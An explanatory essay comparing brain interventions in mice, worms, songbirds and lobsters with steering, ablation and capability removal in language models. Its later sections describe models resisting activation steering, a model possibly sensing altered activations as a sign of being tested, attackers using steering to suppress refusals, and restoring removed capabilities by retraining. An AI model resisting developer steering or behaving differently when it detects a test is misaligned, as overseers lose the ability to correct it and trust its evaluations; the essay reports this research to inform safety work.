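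Restoring a saved copy of a model undoes every change made since it was saved. If a month of fine-tuning made the model better at programming but also more inclined to flatter, restoring the old copy removes both changes. The developer can list exactly how much each weight changed, but can't tell from the list which changes produced the flattery. A geneticist who has inserted a single synapse knows more about which change produced an effect.

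Methods that keep changes separate from the start can undo them one at a time. In GRAM, gradually raising a module's $m_i$ from 0 to 1 fully restores its capability without affecting general performance. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) makes the changes temporary. It stores the weight updates that documents would cause and applies the relevant ones when a question comes in, without changing the permanent weights.

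Easy reversal is a weakness when the aim is to keep a capability away from someone. A thief who copies a GRAM model with its modules can switch them back on, so Roland and colleagues suggest deleting sensitive modules before releasing a model's weights to the public. Even then, users can retrain the model. The team tested this with only about half a million tokens per subject and expects that more tokens would restore part of the capability, as they do in filtered models. Users can also put the missing information in the prompt. Once the weights are public, a developer who finds that they left in too much knowledge can correct only their own copy.

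## Networks that recover from interference

Retraining a model can restore knowledge that a developer deleted from it. Some networks undo an intervention while they are running, without retraining. In mice, the brain can restore the plan for a movement after researchers silence the neurons that held it. One large language model sometimes returns to the user's question after a steering vector pushes it off topic.

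### A planned movement that comes back

Nuo Li, Daie and colleagues studied how mice keep a planned movement in memory (*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, 2016). (Nuo Li is not the Li of the worm experiments.) A mouse feels a pole with its whiskers, waits about a second, and then licks left or right depending on where the pole was. During the wait, many neurons in the premotor cortex, near the front of the brain, fire at different rates before left and right licks. This difference in rate, called the neuron's *selectivity*, shows that the neuron carries information about the plan.

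The team silenced the premotor cortex with light during the wait. The light excites inhibitory neurons, which then quiet the cells around them. The dataset published by Li and colleagues (2016) covers 91 recording sessions in 19 mice. Twelve of the mice were used for recording during silencing and seven for a surgical test.

When the team silenced one hemisphere, that hemisphere quickly regained the activity for the planned lick once the light went off. When they silenced both, neither regained it. This is good evidence that one hemisphere restores its plan with information from the other. In the surgical test, the team cut the *corpus callosum*, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Each hemisphere could still maintain the activity on its own, so each has a full copy of the plan.

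Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, measured how complete the recovery is. After they silenced one side, selectivity at the end of the wait averaged 2.24 spikes per second, about 78% of the 2.87 in normal trials. The mice chose correctly in 77.3% of these trials and 83.9% of normal ones. These are averages from 27 mice, and results varied widely between them. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its selectivity while the other was silent, and recovery was strong. In others, silencing the left side also abolished selectivity on the right, and neither side recovered afterwards.

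A second copy therefore helps only if the disturbance doesn't spread to it. Suppose one number describes how strongly each hemisphere holds the plan, and at each step

$$x_L(t+1) = 0.8\,x_L(t) + 0.2\,x_R(t),$$

with the same rule for the right side. If both start at 1, both stay at 1. Now hold the left at 0 for five steps. The right falls to $0.8^5$, or 0.33, and after the light goes off both sides settle at 0.16. The connection that should have repaired the left side has instead damaged the right. If the right side ignores the left until it has recovered, the right stays at 1 and the left climbs back to 0.67 after five steps and 0.89 after ten. If the light silences both sides, neither has anything to copy and both stay at 0.

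Chen and colleagues found signs of such a gate in their recordings, where one hemisphere's influence on the other depended on the state of activity in the two hemispheres. They also trained artificial networks to withstand disturbances, and the networks developed separate, redundant copies too. The arrangement in mice depended partly on the task. The left hemisphere usually dominated when the pole touched the right whiskers, and the balance shifted when the team moved the pole to the left.

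Activity also recovers selectively, returning along the directions that determine the coming movement. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* explains this with a quadratic cost function. If the function penalizes only errors that would change the movement, the best controller corrects only those errors.

But recovery can also end in the wrong plan. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, reports that after stimulation, activity in the mouse premotor cortex either returned to the pattern for the original choice or switched to the pattern for the other one. This suggests that the network has two stable states, so weak stimulation has no lasting effect but stronger stimulation can reverse the decision. A linear model would predict a response proportional to the stimulation, which would mislead anyone trying to choose how strongly to stimulate.

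The copies in the two hemispheres may also share a weak point. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, Chabrol, Blot and Mrsic-Flogel (2019) silenced an output of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and preparatory activity in the premotor cortex fell almost at once. When both hemispheres depend on an input that is lost, the second copy is probably little help.

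### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

A behaviour can fail when researchers silence a brain area even if that area doesn't produce the behaviour. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* by comparing sudden silencing of an area with permanent damage to it. They studied the motor cortex in rats that had learned a precise pattern of movements, and an area called Nif in songbirds. Sudden silencing badly disrupted the movements and the songs, but after permanent damage both skills recovered on their own.

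The songbirds show how this can happen. Nif sends signals to HVC, an area that helps to produce the song. When Nif suddenly goes quiet, HVC loses an input that normally keeps its activity in the right range, and it works less well. Over several days HVC readjusts and the song returns. The song had depended on Nif only to keep HVC working normally. Neurocritic (2015), in *This Week in Neuroblunders*, points out that some of the first songs after the damage were severely degraded, so a researcher who tested the birds only on the first day would have seen much the same result with either method.

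*Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, describes a case from eye movements in which temporary and permanent damage also led to different results. Stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes the eyes move. Permanent loss of one area impairs eye movements only briefly, unless the other is lost too. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the difference did not surprise him, because the brain works on several time scales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

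Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, warn that such experiments are especially hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. Most of what a language model does is probably spread out in this way. If ablating a feature makes a model's answers incoherent, the feature may have carried the ability, or the later layers may have received activations unlike any in training. After Cloud's team deleted their model's virology neurons, a short round of training repaired the model, which suggests that unfamiliar activations had caused the problem. A similar round of training after any ablation would distinguish the two explanations with little compute, provided that the training text doesn't teach the missing ability again.

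### Adaptation over days and months

Falling scores in patients with long-term stimulation can't show whether the cause is adaptation or disease, but animal experiments can separate the two. The clearest case is *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, in which researchers used light to suppress part of the motor cortex on one side whenever a mouse had to move its eyes to the opposite side. On the first day, the mice could hardly make the movement. After about a week (6.8 days on average in six mice), they could make it again, even during the suppression.

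More neurons in the other, intact hemisphere now responded to the movement, and suppressing that hemisphere as well impaired the movement again. So the intact hemisphere had taken over. This differs from the recovery of a planned lick, in which the other hemisphere already had the information and passed it back within the same trial.

Recovery can take months and need not restore the original activity. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some inhibitory neurons in a song area of zebra finches. This badly disrupted the birds' songs for about two months. The songs then recovered, although the brain activity had only partly returned to normal. A controller tuned during the first week would have been acting on a different circuit by the third month.

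### A language model that restarts its answer

A language model's weights don't change while it writes, so it cannot adapt in this slow way, but it can still recover within a single answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families to explain everyday tasks, such as organising a closet, and steered them toward unrelated subjects as they answered.

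The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic also used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a network rewrites a model's activations $h$ as a weighted sum of directions,

$$h \approx \sum_k f_k\,d_k.$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction, and $f_k$ is its strength. For any one token, nearly all the $f_k$ are zero. A direction together with its strength is called a *latent*. Many latents match a concept people can name, such as cooking terms, though the automatic labels are often unreliable. To steer, the team added a multiple of one $d_k$ to the activations at every token the model generated. To silence a latent, they subtracted its current contribution, $f_k d_k$.

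For each latent, the team looked for the steering strength at which the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92. Another language model scored the attempts and marked a new one only where the text explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right".

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered with a latent related to body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

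Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. No model restarted in any of 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. Arbitrary directions made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect probably doesn't come from a quirk of the autoencoder.

It is less clear that size explains the difference between models. Only one of the five is large, and its training also differs from that of the others. McKenzie and colleagues chose to steer it at layer 33 of 80 after seeing clearer results there, possibly because this leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. The count also misses answers that gradually return to the subject without an explicit correction. The team tried to score these, but their judge gave them far higher scores than a person did, so they left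 those scores out of their claims.

### Silencing 26 latents

To find out what produces the restarts, the team shuffled Llama's normal answers so that each was paired with the wrong question. They then searched for latents whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs, and found 26. The table shows the effect of silencing these latents and the effect of prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

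| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Answers that restarted | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 latents silenced | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random latents silenced | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Told to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Silencing the 26 latents cut restarts by about a quarter and left the quality of first attempts almost unchanged. Silencing random latents with similar activity had no such effect, which is good evidence that the 26 contribute to restarts. They can't be the whole cause, since about three quarters of the restarts remained.

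The latents also don't simply detect off-topic text. About half were no more active during it, or were less active. On 20 new questions, silencing either the 18 latents that had been more active off topic or the other eight reduced recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues put the reduction on these questions at 30% to 45%, but silencing all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a 24% reduction. That is a drop from about 12 answers to nine, which could easily be chance.

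The instruction to watch for drift had a much larger effect. Restarts became four times as common, but the share that helped stayed near half. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a similar result. The training data were invented answers containing a drift off topic, an admission of it and a recovery. Only the recovery counted towards the training loss, so that the model would not learn to drift. Afterwards Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often but no more successfully, so a model can evidently learn the phrases of self-correction without getting better at correcting itself.

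### Reading the text or sensing the push

A restart might mean that the model has detected the interference in its own activations, or only that it has processed its own strange text. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues placed the openings of steered, off-topic answers at the start of Llama's reply and let the model continue without steering.

The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the off-topic opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

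Staying on topic afterwards is a separate matter, because the vector keeps pushing. Recent on-topic words might be all that holds the answer in place. The team tested this with 447 recovered answers and scored how relevant the steered text was in each of three conditions:

| What came before the scored text | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
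| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounted for only about half of the gain that followed a real correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of a correction may guide the model more strongly than ordinary text does, or that correcting may activate other internal processes.

Some of the extra quality may simply be luck, because the 447 answers were selected for having improved, while the comparison text was not. One could check by cutting each recovered answer off just after the correction, letting the steered model continue it many times, and averaging all the results, including the failures.

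Jack Lindsey's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025) provides better evidence that models can detect interference directly. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the vector for a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Naming the concept is weak evidence, since the vector makes related words more likely anyway. The stronger evidence is that the model sometimes reported an injected thought *before* it had written anything related to the concept, when it had no odd text from which to infer the injection.

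The two results are compatible if models can sense interference, but unreliably, and Llama relies mostly on reading the text. In another prompt, McKenzie told the model that an autoencoder latent was steering it and named the latent. This helped less than telling it to watch for drift, so recovery is apparently limited by something other than knowing what was injected.

Some safety tests, such as Anthropic's, have used steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. If the model can detect, even unreliably, that someone has altered its activations, it could take this as a sign of a test.

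### Where the intact copy is

The mouse restores its plan from the hemisphere that the light did not reach. Llama may recover in a similar way by using the user's question. The team steered the tokens the model wrote, but the question stayed in the context, so the model could use it when generating every later token. Similarly, in OpenVLA, changing the robot's goal at a single late token failed while the original instruction remained available to the tokens after it.

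If this is right, steering the question's tokens as well should make recovery much rarer, just as silencing both hemispheres did in the mouse. This would be easy to test. The comparison is limited, though, because the mouse has a spare copy of the plan itself, while the question gives the model only the answer's topic. The model has to work out the answer again while still being steered, which may be why so many restarts fail.

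The closest equivalent to slow adaptation in a language model is training while a steering vector is active, as in preventative steering. McKenzie and colleagues' fine-tuning did not produce real resistance to steering, and they suggest training under active steering as a way to produce it. If this works, developers could also use it to build models that are harder for anyone to steer, including the developers themselves.

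### Resistance to harmful and helpful steering

McKenzie and colleagues warn that although resistance could protect a model from someone who alters its activations to make it misbehave, it could also undo steering that a developer uses for safety, because the model can't distinguish between the two kinds of intervention.

The protection looks weak for now. More than 96% of steered answers showed no explicit recovery. A person who can change a model's activations can usually also change its prompt and weights, and so remove any resistance. Resistance could hinder developers' own steering more as their models get larger. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which contrastive steering was less effective in larger models. A-LQR's weaker result on the largest model in Skifstad's tests fits this pattern.

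These results don't show how a model would respond to steering for honesty or harmlessness, a question McKenzie's team leaves open. They steered toward unrelated, concrete subjects and filtered out the more abstract latents, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. Steering for honesty may provoke few restarts, because honesty is abstract and a more honest answer still answers the question.

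Steering toward refusal could be different, because refusing a harmful request departs from what the user asked, much as a paragraph about body positions departs from a question about probability. A vector that suppresses refusals instead produces text that fits the request. Correction that depends on whether the text matches the question might therefore interfere with a developer's vector for inducing refusals but not with an attacker's vector for suppressing them. This is a guess, but it can be tested. If it is right, the dilemma is worse than it would be if correction interfered with both vectors equally.

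A developer who watches only the activations could miss the problem. In these experiments, the answer returned to the subject while the vector was still being added, so a projection onto that vector might stay close to its setpoint even as the text moved away from what the developer wanted. Counting restarts in the output would detect the explicit cases. A prompt might reduce restarts, as McKenzie and colleagues suggest, but it could also discourage the model from correcting its ordinary mistakes. Their experiments can't measure this side effect, because the unsteered models never restarted on any of the questions.

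## What the cases share and where brains and artificial networks differ

The nine cases differ in what the controller can measure, what it can change, and how its designers arrived at the rule connecting the two. In the table, "model-based" means the designers calculated the control from a map or a set of equations, and "learned" means training produced it.

| Case | Measurement | Intervention | Loop | Method | Target | Result |
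|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated worm | Position, odour signal, present current | Current into two types of interneuron, or new connections | Closed for the current, open for the connections | Learned | Approach an odour, or reverse that response | Worm reached the odour; two-connection circuits agreed with work on real worms |
| Living worm | Position and posture on camera | Light on or off | Closed | Learned | A chosen point in the dish | Success in five of six genetic lines |
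| Wiring diagrams | Connections | Killing one neuron, or a pulse of current | Open | Model-based | Predict which neurons matter, or how activity responds | Five of five predictions right in worms; about 0.1% of variation explained in patients |
| Adaptive brain stimulation | Beta rhythm | Current | Closed | Thresholds tuned by clinicians | Beta between two thresholds | 91% of patients met a lenient goal |
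| Language-model steering (A-LQR) | Strength of a feature at each layer | Activations | Closed | Model-based | A setpoint for the feature | Toxic outputs fell from 5.14% to 0.12% in Llama-3-8B |
| Activation capping | Projection onto the Assistant Axis | Activations | Closed | Threshold from sample answers | Projection above a minimum | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks |
| Robot policy (CTRL-STEER) | Arm's height or speed | Ten neurons | Closed | PID rule, or learned | A higher or faster arm | Almost no change in height or speed on the main tasks |
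| Gradient routing | Labels on training data | Weights | Mostly open | Learned | A capability confined to a removable part | Removed biology as hard to relearn as after strict filtering |
| Recovery from interference | Brain activity or text after a disturbance | Silencing a hemisphere, or pushing activations off topic | Open | Fixed disturbance | None (a test of what comes back) | Mice regained about 78% of the normal signal; Llama restarted and improved 3.8% of answers |

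Each team chose its own standard of success, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that success rarely depends on a sophisticated controller. An on-off light worked in worms and a simple threshold rule worked in patients, and in both cases researchers already knew that the intervention had an effect. Neither of the robot's two controllers achieved much on the main tasks, and its designers had chosen the neurons without first testing whether intervening on them had an effect.

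Feedback also helped less than the number of closed-loop systems suggests. It is necessary when the starting point varies, as with a worm that may be anywhere in the dish. But most patients did about as well on a constant current, and the benefit for language models was clear mainly in Qwen-2.5-14B.

### Access and repeatability

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation for any number of prompts. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists this first among the reasons that studying them is easier than neuroscience. The recordings contain no noise, the neurons don't tire, and a researcher who forgot to record something can go back to exactly the same neurons.

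Activity is much harder to measure in brains than in artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, reports nearly complete recordings of single neurons only for *C. elegans* and the zebrafish. The largest mouse recordings it cites reach a million neurons at once, a small part of the brain. Cortical neurons are also noisy. Suppose that stimulation raises a neuron's rate by 1 spike per second on average, and that single trials vary by about 5 spikes per second. After 100 trials, the average is still uncertain by about 0.5 spikes per second. In a language model, comparing two runs on the same prompt, one with steering and one without, gives the effect almost exactly.

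Two runs of an artificial network can also start from exactly the same state. An animal or patient given two treatments in turn changes between them, which complicated the trials of adaptive brain stimulation.

Researchers in different laboratories can also study identical copies of an artificial network, but each animal they study has a different brain. The essay describes InceptionV1, a widely studied image network in which researchers at different institutions know one particular unit as a car detector. Such networks also reuse the same weights across the picture, so there are fewer distinct neurons to study. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, whereas the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for a person to look at each.

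Artificial networks have a very large advantage for running experiments, but it shrinks when researchers try to interpret the measurements. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of the units in language models respond to a single concept, depending on the model and the criterion. Most of the others respond to several unrelated things. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, full access to the robot policy did not prevent a poor choice of neurons.

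Brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks in one respect. In parts of the cortex, neurons with similar functions lie close together, so an electrode reaches a group of cells with related roles. Neighboring numbers in a transformer's list of activations are usually no more related in function than distant ones.

Complete access also makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. The robot policy has about 350,000 neurons. A researcher who compares each one with the height of the arm, and accepts any match that would occur by chance one time in a hundred, will get about 3,500 matches even if no neuron has anything to do with height. Checking the matches against new recordings would rule out most of them, and new recordings are far easier to collect from a network than from an animal.

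### Adding an input or changing the gain

A single unit is enough to show three things that a controller can change:

$$y = g\,(w x) + b.$$

Here $x$ is the activity arriving from another unit, $w$ is the strength of the connection, $b$ is an outside input, and the *gain* $g$ sets how strongly the unit responds to what arrives. (A controller's gain, such as $K$ in LQR, is a different quantity.) Electrodes and steering vectors change $b$. Rewiring changes $w$, and Kim and Shlizerman write it as adding a matrix of changes to the original connectome, $G^* = G^0 + \Delta G$. The brain's own modulating chemicals often change $g$. Multiplying the gain by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by 1.5, but the change is temporary and keeps the weights in proportion.

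Suppose that $wx$ is 2 when a request is dangerous and 0 when it is harmless, and that $y$ is how cautiously the model answers. With a gain of 1 and no added input, $y$ is 2 for dangerous requests and 0 for harmless ones. Adding 1 gives 3 and 1, while raising the gain to 1.5 gives 3 and 0. A test on dangerous requests alone couldn't distinguish the two methods. On harmless requests, only the added input makes the model needlessly cautious. But if the model fails to recognise a danger, so that $wx$ is 0, raising the gain has no effect, while an added input still makes the model more cautious.

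Gain can also change how activity develops over time. Take a unit that feeds back 0.9 of its activity at every step:

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,g\,x(t) + b.$$

With a gain of 1, a constant input of 0.5 makes the unit settle at 5 instead of 0, but disturbances fade as fast as they do without the input. Raising the gain to 1.05 makes disturbances last nearly twice as long, and above about 1.11, activity grows without limit. In a linear system, an added input of fixed size can't cause that kind of instability, which is a good reason to prefer added inputs when safety matters.

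In simulations of the motor cortex, changing neurons' gains can change the movement a network produces without any change in wiring. In one network of 200 neurons, a learning rule based on rewards adjusted only the gains to produce a new reaching movement. After a few thousand rounds, the same starting activity led to the new movement instead of the old one. Learning worked about as well when the neurons were sorted at random into 20 groups, each with one shared gain. In a network of 400 neurons, another set of gains made a half-second movement last five times as long. The chemicals that modulate gain in the brain spread too widely to adjust one neuron at a time, so the success with groups makes it more plausible that a brain could work this way, though it isn't evidence that one does.

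In a nonlinear network, adding a constant current and changing the gain have overlapping effects, since both can control the speed of the network's activity. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* describes models of circuits that jump between several stable patterns of activity. Changing the constant current into such a circuit raises or lowers the barriers between patterns, which makes the jumps slower or faster.

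A developer can change $b$, $w$ or $g$ in an artificial network exactly and separately, whereas an electrode supplies a current whose effect depends on the tissue. Some methods already change gains without calling them that. Removing the part of an activation that lies along a steering vector sets the gain in that direction to 0, and the switches on GRAM's modules are also gains. The motor cortex simulations suggest training a few shared gains for groups of units in a language model and comparing them with a steering vector on both relevant and irrelevant prompts.

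### Activity that a network never produces by itself

A strong enough intervention can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested how hard it is for a brain to produce such states. Two monkeys moved a cursor with the activity of 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex, each unit the signal from one electrode. A computer translated that activity into the cursor's velocity, so the researchers knew exactly how each pattern would move it.

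The units did not vary independently. Each day, the team identified ten patterns of joint activity that captured most of the units' shared variation. They called the space of all combinations of these patterns the *intrinsic manifold*. Then they changed the computer's translation. The monkey could master some changes by combining the existing patterns, while others required new ones.

In a simplified case, two units always rise and fall together, and the cursor's velocity is their sum. If the computer reverses the sign, the monkey can adapt by producing low activity where it used to produce high. If the velocity becomes the difference between the two units, the cursor stays still because they never fire separately. The changes in the experiment were less extreme, and the team chose them so that both kinds made the monkeys equally bad at the task at first.

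The monkeys mostly regained good control within hours in the 42 sessions with the first kind of change, but improved very little in the 54 sessions with the second. When the original translation returned, they were briefly worse at it after the first kind, a sign that they had learned something, but not after the second. The team also matched the two kinds for how much individual units would have to change, so the natural patterns are the best explanation for the difference. Sadtler and colleagues expect that practice over several days might produce new patterns.

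This experiment measured what activity a brain can learn to produce. Steering a language model imposes a state from outside, so how the later layers respond to an unnatural activation matters more than whether the model could learn to produce it.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered state almost certainly matches no state that any prompt could produce. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so they can be listed, and the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous activation space. A shift by a steering vector has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one of these points. The proof covers the usual difference-in-means vectors. It also shows that a vector designed to match a natural state at one token fails to match at the next. The team searched for matching prompts in three open models, both with an algorithm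 that recovers prompts from natural activations and with long lists of worked examples, and found none.

Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a device that moves a muscle by external stimulation, and conclude that harmful behaviour under steering is not evidence that users could obtain it with a prompt. The conclusion is right as a warning, but the proof supports less than it may seem to, because it does not distinguish small shifts from large ones. If the natural states were the whole numbers on a line, a random shift of a billionth would miss them as surely as a shift of a half. A prompt also need not match a steered state exactly, since a *nearby* state could produce the same harmful answer. The strength of the warning therefore depends on how far steering goes from natural states, and in which direction.

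Some evidence on direction comes from tasks whose answers have a natural order. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop, in the order of the week, so a straight line from Monday to Thursday leaves the loop. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, the line's midpoint would be 0.78 from the nearest point on the circle. When the team moved the activations along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words. When they followed the curve, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model whose activations track the average of a set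 of numbers. Straight-line steering distorted the predictions, while following the curve kept them much closer to the intended ones.

These are favourable cases, because researchers know the right order of the days and can collect examples of every intermediate answer. Nobody has a comparable set of examples running from dishonest to honest. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a more general model, in which the output gets steadily worse as stronger steering moves activations further from the natural region. But this relationship is an assumption of the model, so the model isn't evidence for it.

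Models also tolerate a good deal of steering, which any account based on unnatural states has to explain. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that the layers pull activations back towards natural ones. They rotated an activation through every angle without changing its length and measured how several layers spread the resulting points apart or squeezed them together. The layers squeezed points together around natural activations, but usually spread them apart at a barrier between two natural activations. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics had no such barrier. Barrier height distinguished the two kinds of pair with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

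A *basin* is a region in which activations move towards each other. Suppose each layer moves a number halfway to 0 or to 10, whichever is closer. If the number is pushed from 0 to 4, the next layers move it to 2, then 1, and the push soon has no effect. If it is pushed to 6, they move it to 8, then 9, and it ends near 10. Someone who tested only pushes up to 4 would conclude that the network resists steering, even though a push to 6 steers it. Similarly, when the mouse's premotor cortex is stimulated, either the effect fades or the planned lick reverses.

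In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell into different basins, and moving the activations at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Finlayson and colleagues also set the steering strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed inside the target basin. When steering from English to Chinese, this reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19% and raised Chinese tokens by 4% compared with a fixed strength. The gain was modest but needed no tuning. The four models all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and some of the tests removed nearly all the preceding text, so the basins may look different in a large model partway through a long task.

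Neither brains nor language models have a clear advantage on this point. An operator can set a language model's internal state to anything, which allows more behaviours but also makes it easy to produce states that the later layers weren't trained to handle. An electrode can also produce unnatural activity, but in far fewer ways.

### Different circuits with the same behaviour

Even a control that keeps a network within its natural states may fail in another network that behaves identically. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed why, using the lobster's version of the small stomach circuit that biologists also study in crabs. They simulated 20,250,000 versions of a simplified three-neuron model of the circuit, combining five or six strengths for each of seven synapses with five or six variants of each neuron.

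The researchers then compared every simulated rhythm with recordings from 99 lobsters, on 15 features such as how long each neuron's bursts last. In 452,516 versions, or 2.2%, all 15 were within the range found in the animals. These circuits had very little else in common. In one pair with nearly the same rhythm, every property the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three. Six of the seven synapses could have any of the tested strengths, including zero, but the seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

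In a chain of three units, the first sends its activity $x$ to the second with strength $w_1$, and the second sends its activity to the third with strength $w_2$, so the output is $w_1 w_2 x$.

| Circuit | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output without a push | Effect of adding 1 to the middle unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | $6x$ | +3 |
| B | 6 | 1 | $6x$ | +1 |
| C | −2 | −3 | $6x$ | −3 |

No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish A, B and C. A push tuned on A is too weak in B, and feedback could correct that by pushing harder. In C the push has the opposite effect, so the same feedback would increase the error. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing two circuits can reveal differences that are not visible in their normal activity. A small test push is therefore sensible before using any control in a new network.

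The simulations do not establish whether circuits in living lobsters vary as much as the simulated ones. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examine the conclusion that they do, in light of their own experiments and models. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that a real circuit also has to work under many different modulating chemicals, which might rule out some of the versions they counted. Still, the simulations establish that very different circuits can produce the same rhythm, which is enough reason to test transfer instead of assuming it.

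Artificial networks have a clear advantage over brains, because every copy of a model has identical weights and a control that works in one copy works in all of them. That advantage is lost when a new model is trained, because separately trained models don't share coordinates. The thousandth number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the thousandth in another's. Recalculating the vector for each model solves that problem but doesn't guarantee the same effect. Mean-AcT worked well in Gemma-2-2B but not in Qwen-2.5-14B, although each model had its own vectors. Developers who replace a model every few months would have to repeat both the calculation and the safety tests, even if the new model gave the same answers as the old one.

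### Whether to borrow from neuroscience

Mineault and colleagues make the broadest case for borrowing from the brain to make AI safer. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate. The researchers evaluate eight ways of learning from this example, from simulating brains in detail to training AI systems on brain recordings, and favour those that would improve safety without making AI much more capable.

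The proposal closest to steering is to use neuroscience's methods on artificial networks. Researchers in both fields study systems that nobody designed to be understood, and neuroscientists have studied theirs for decades longer. Stimulation already corresponds to steering, lesions to ablation, and sparse coding to sparse autoencoders. The roadmap recommends borrowing more from the study of wiring diagrams and from the analysis of dynamical systems, which includes the basins that Finlayson and colleagues later described.

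Another proposal is to copy parts of the brain's reward system. Many human rewards have a setpoint. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person, but only until the thirst is gone, while a typical artificial agent gets as much reward for the thousandth unit of something as for the first. An agent whose reward for holding $x$ units is $x$ always gains from having more, but one whose reward is $-(x-10)^2$ has no reason to go past 10. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an agent of the second kind, told to make paperclips, would lose interest before it did serious damage. That seems likely in simple cases, but a capable agent might still go to extremes to make sure that it had exactly 10 and would never lose one.

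Several objections come from the roadmap itself. Many of neuroscience's methods exist to cope with noisy, partial recordings, a problem that artificial networks don't have. Some of the most powerful methods apply to recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back on itself. Transformers have no obvious equivalent of this feedback unless one treats successive layers as steps in time. Researchers working on artificial networks may also have already adopted the useful ideas.

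The language-model steering cases support that last doubt. PID control and LQR came from engineering, and the researchers who applied them to transformers didn't need data from brains.

Brain recordings may also contain too little information about the mechanisms that produced them. The roadmap describes language models trained either to predict the next word or to translate German into English. Both kinds had internal activity that predicted listeners' brain responses equally well. As with the lobster, different mechanisms fit the same data, which makes it very difficult to copy the brain's real goals from recordings. On a benchmark that compares image models with visual areas of the brain, scores had hardly changed in six years.

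The larger proposals also face a timing problem, because neural recording is improving more slowly than AI computing power is growing. By the roadmap's figures, the number of neurons that electrodes can record doubles every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Even at the slower rate, computing power grows about 75-fold in the time electrode recordings take to double. Imaging capacity doubles every 1.6 years, which is faster than electrodes but still slower than computing power.

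People are also a doubtful model of safety, because they fight wars, hold prejudices and are easily manipulated. Mineault and colleagues answer that researchers should copy selected properties, such as robust perception, and leave the rest. This is reasonable for perception, which researchers can test separately, but cooperation is harder to copy on its own because nobody knows which other human traits it depends on.

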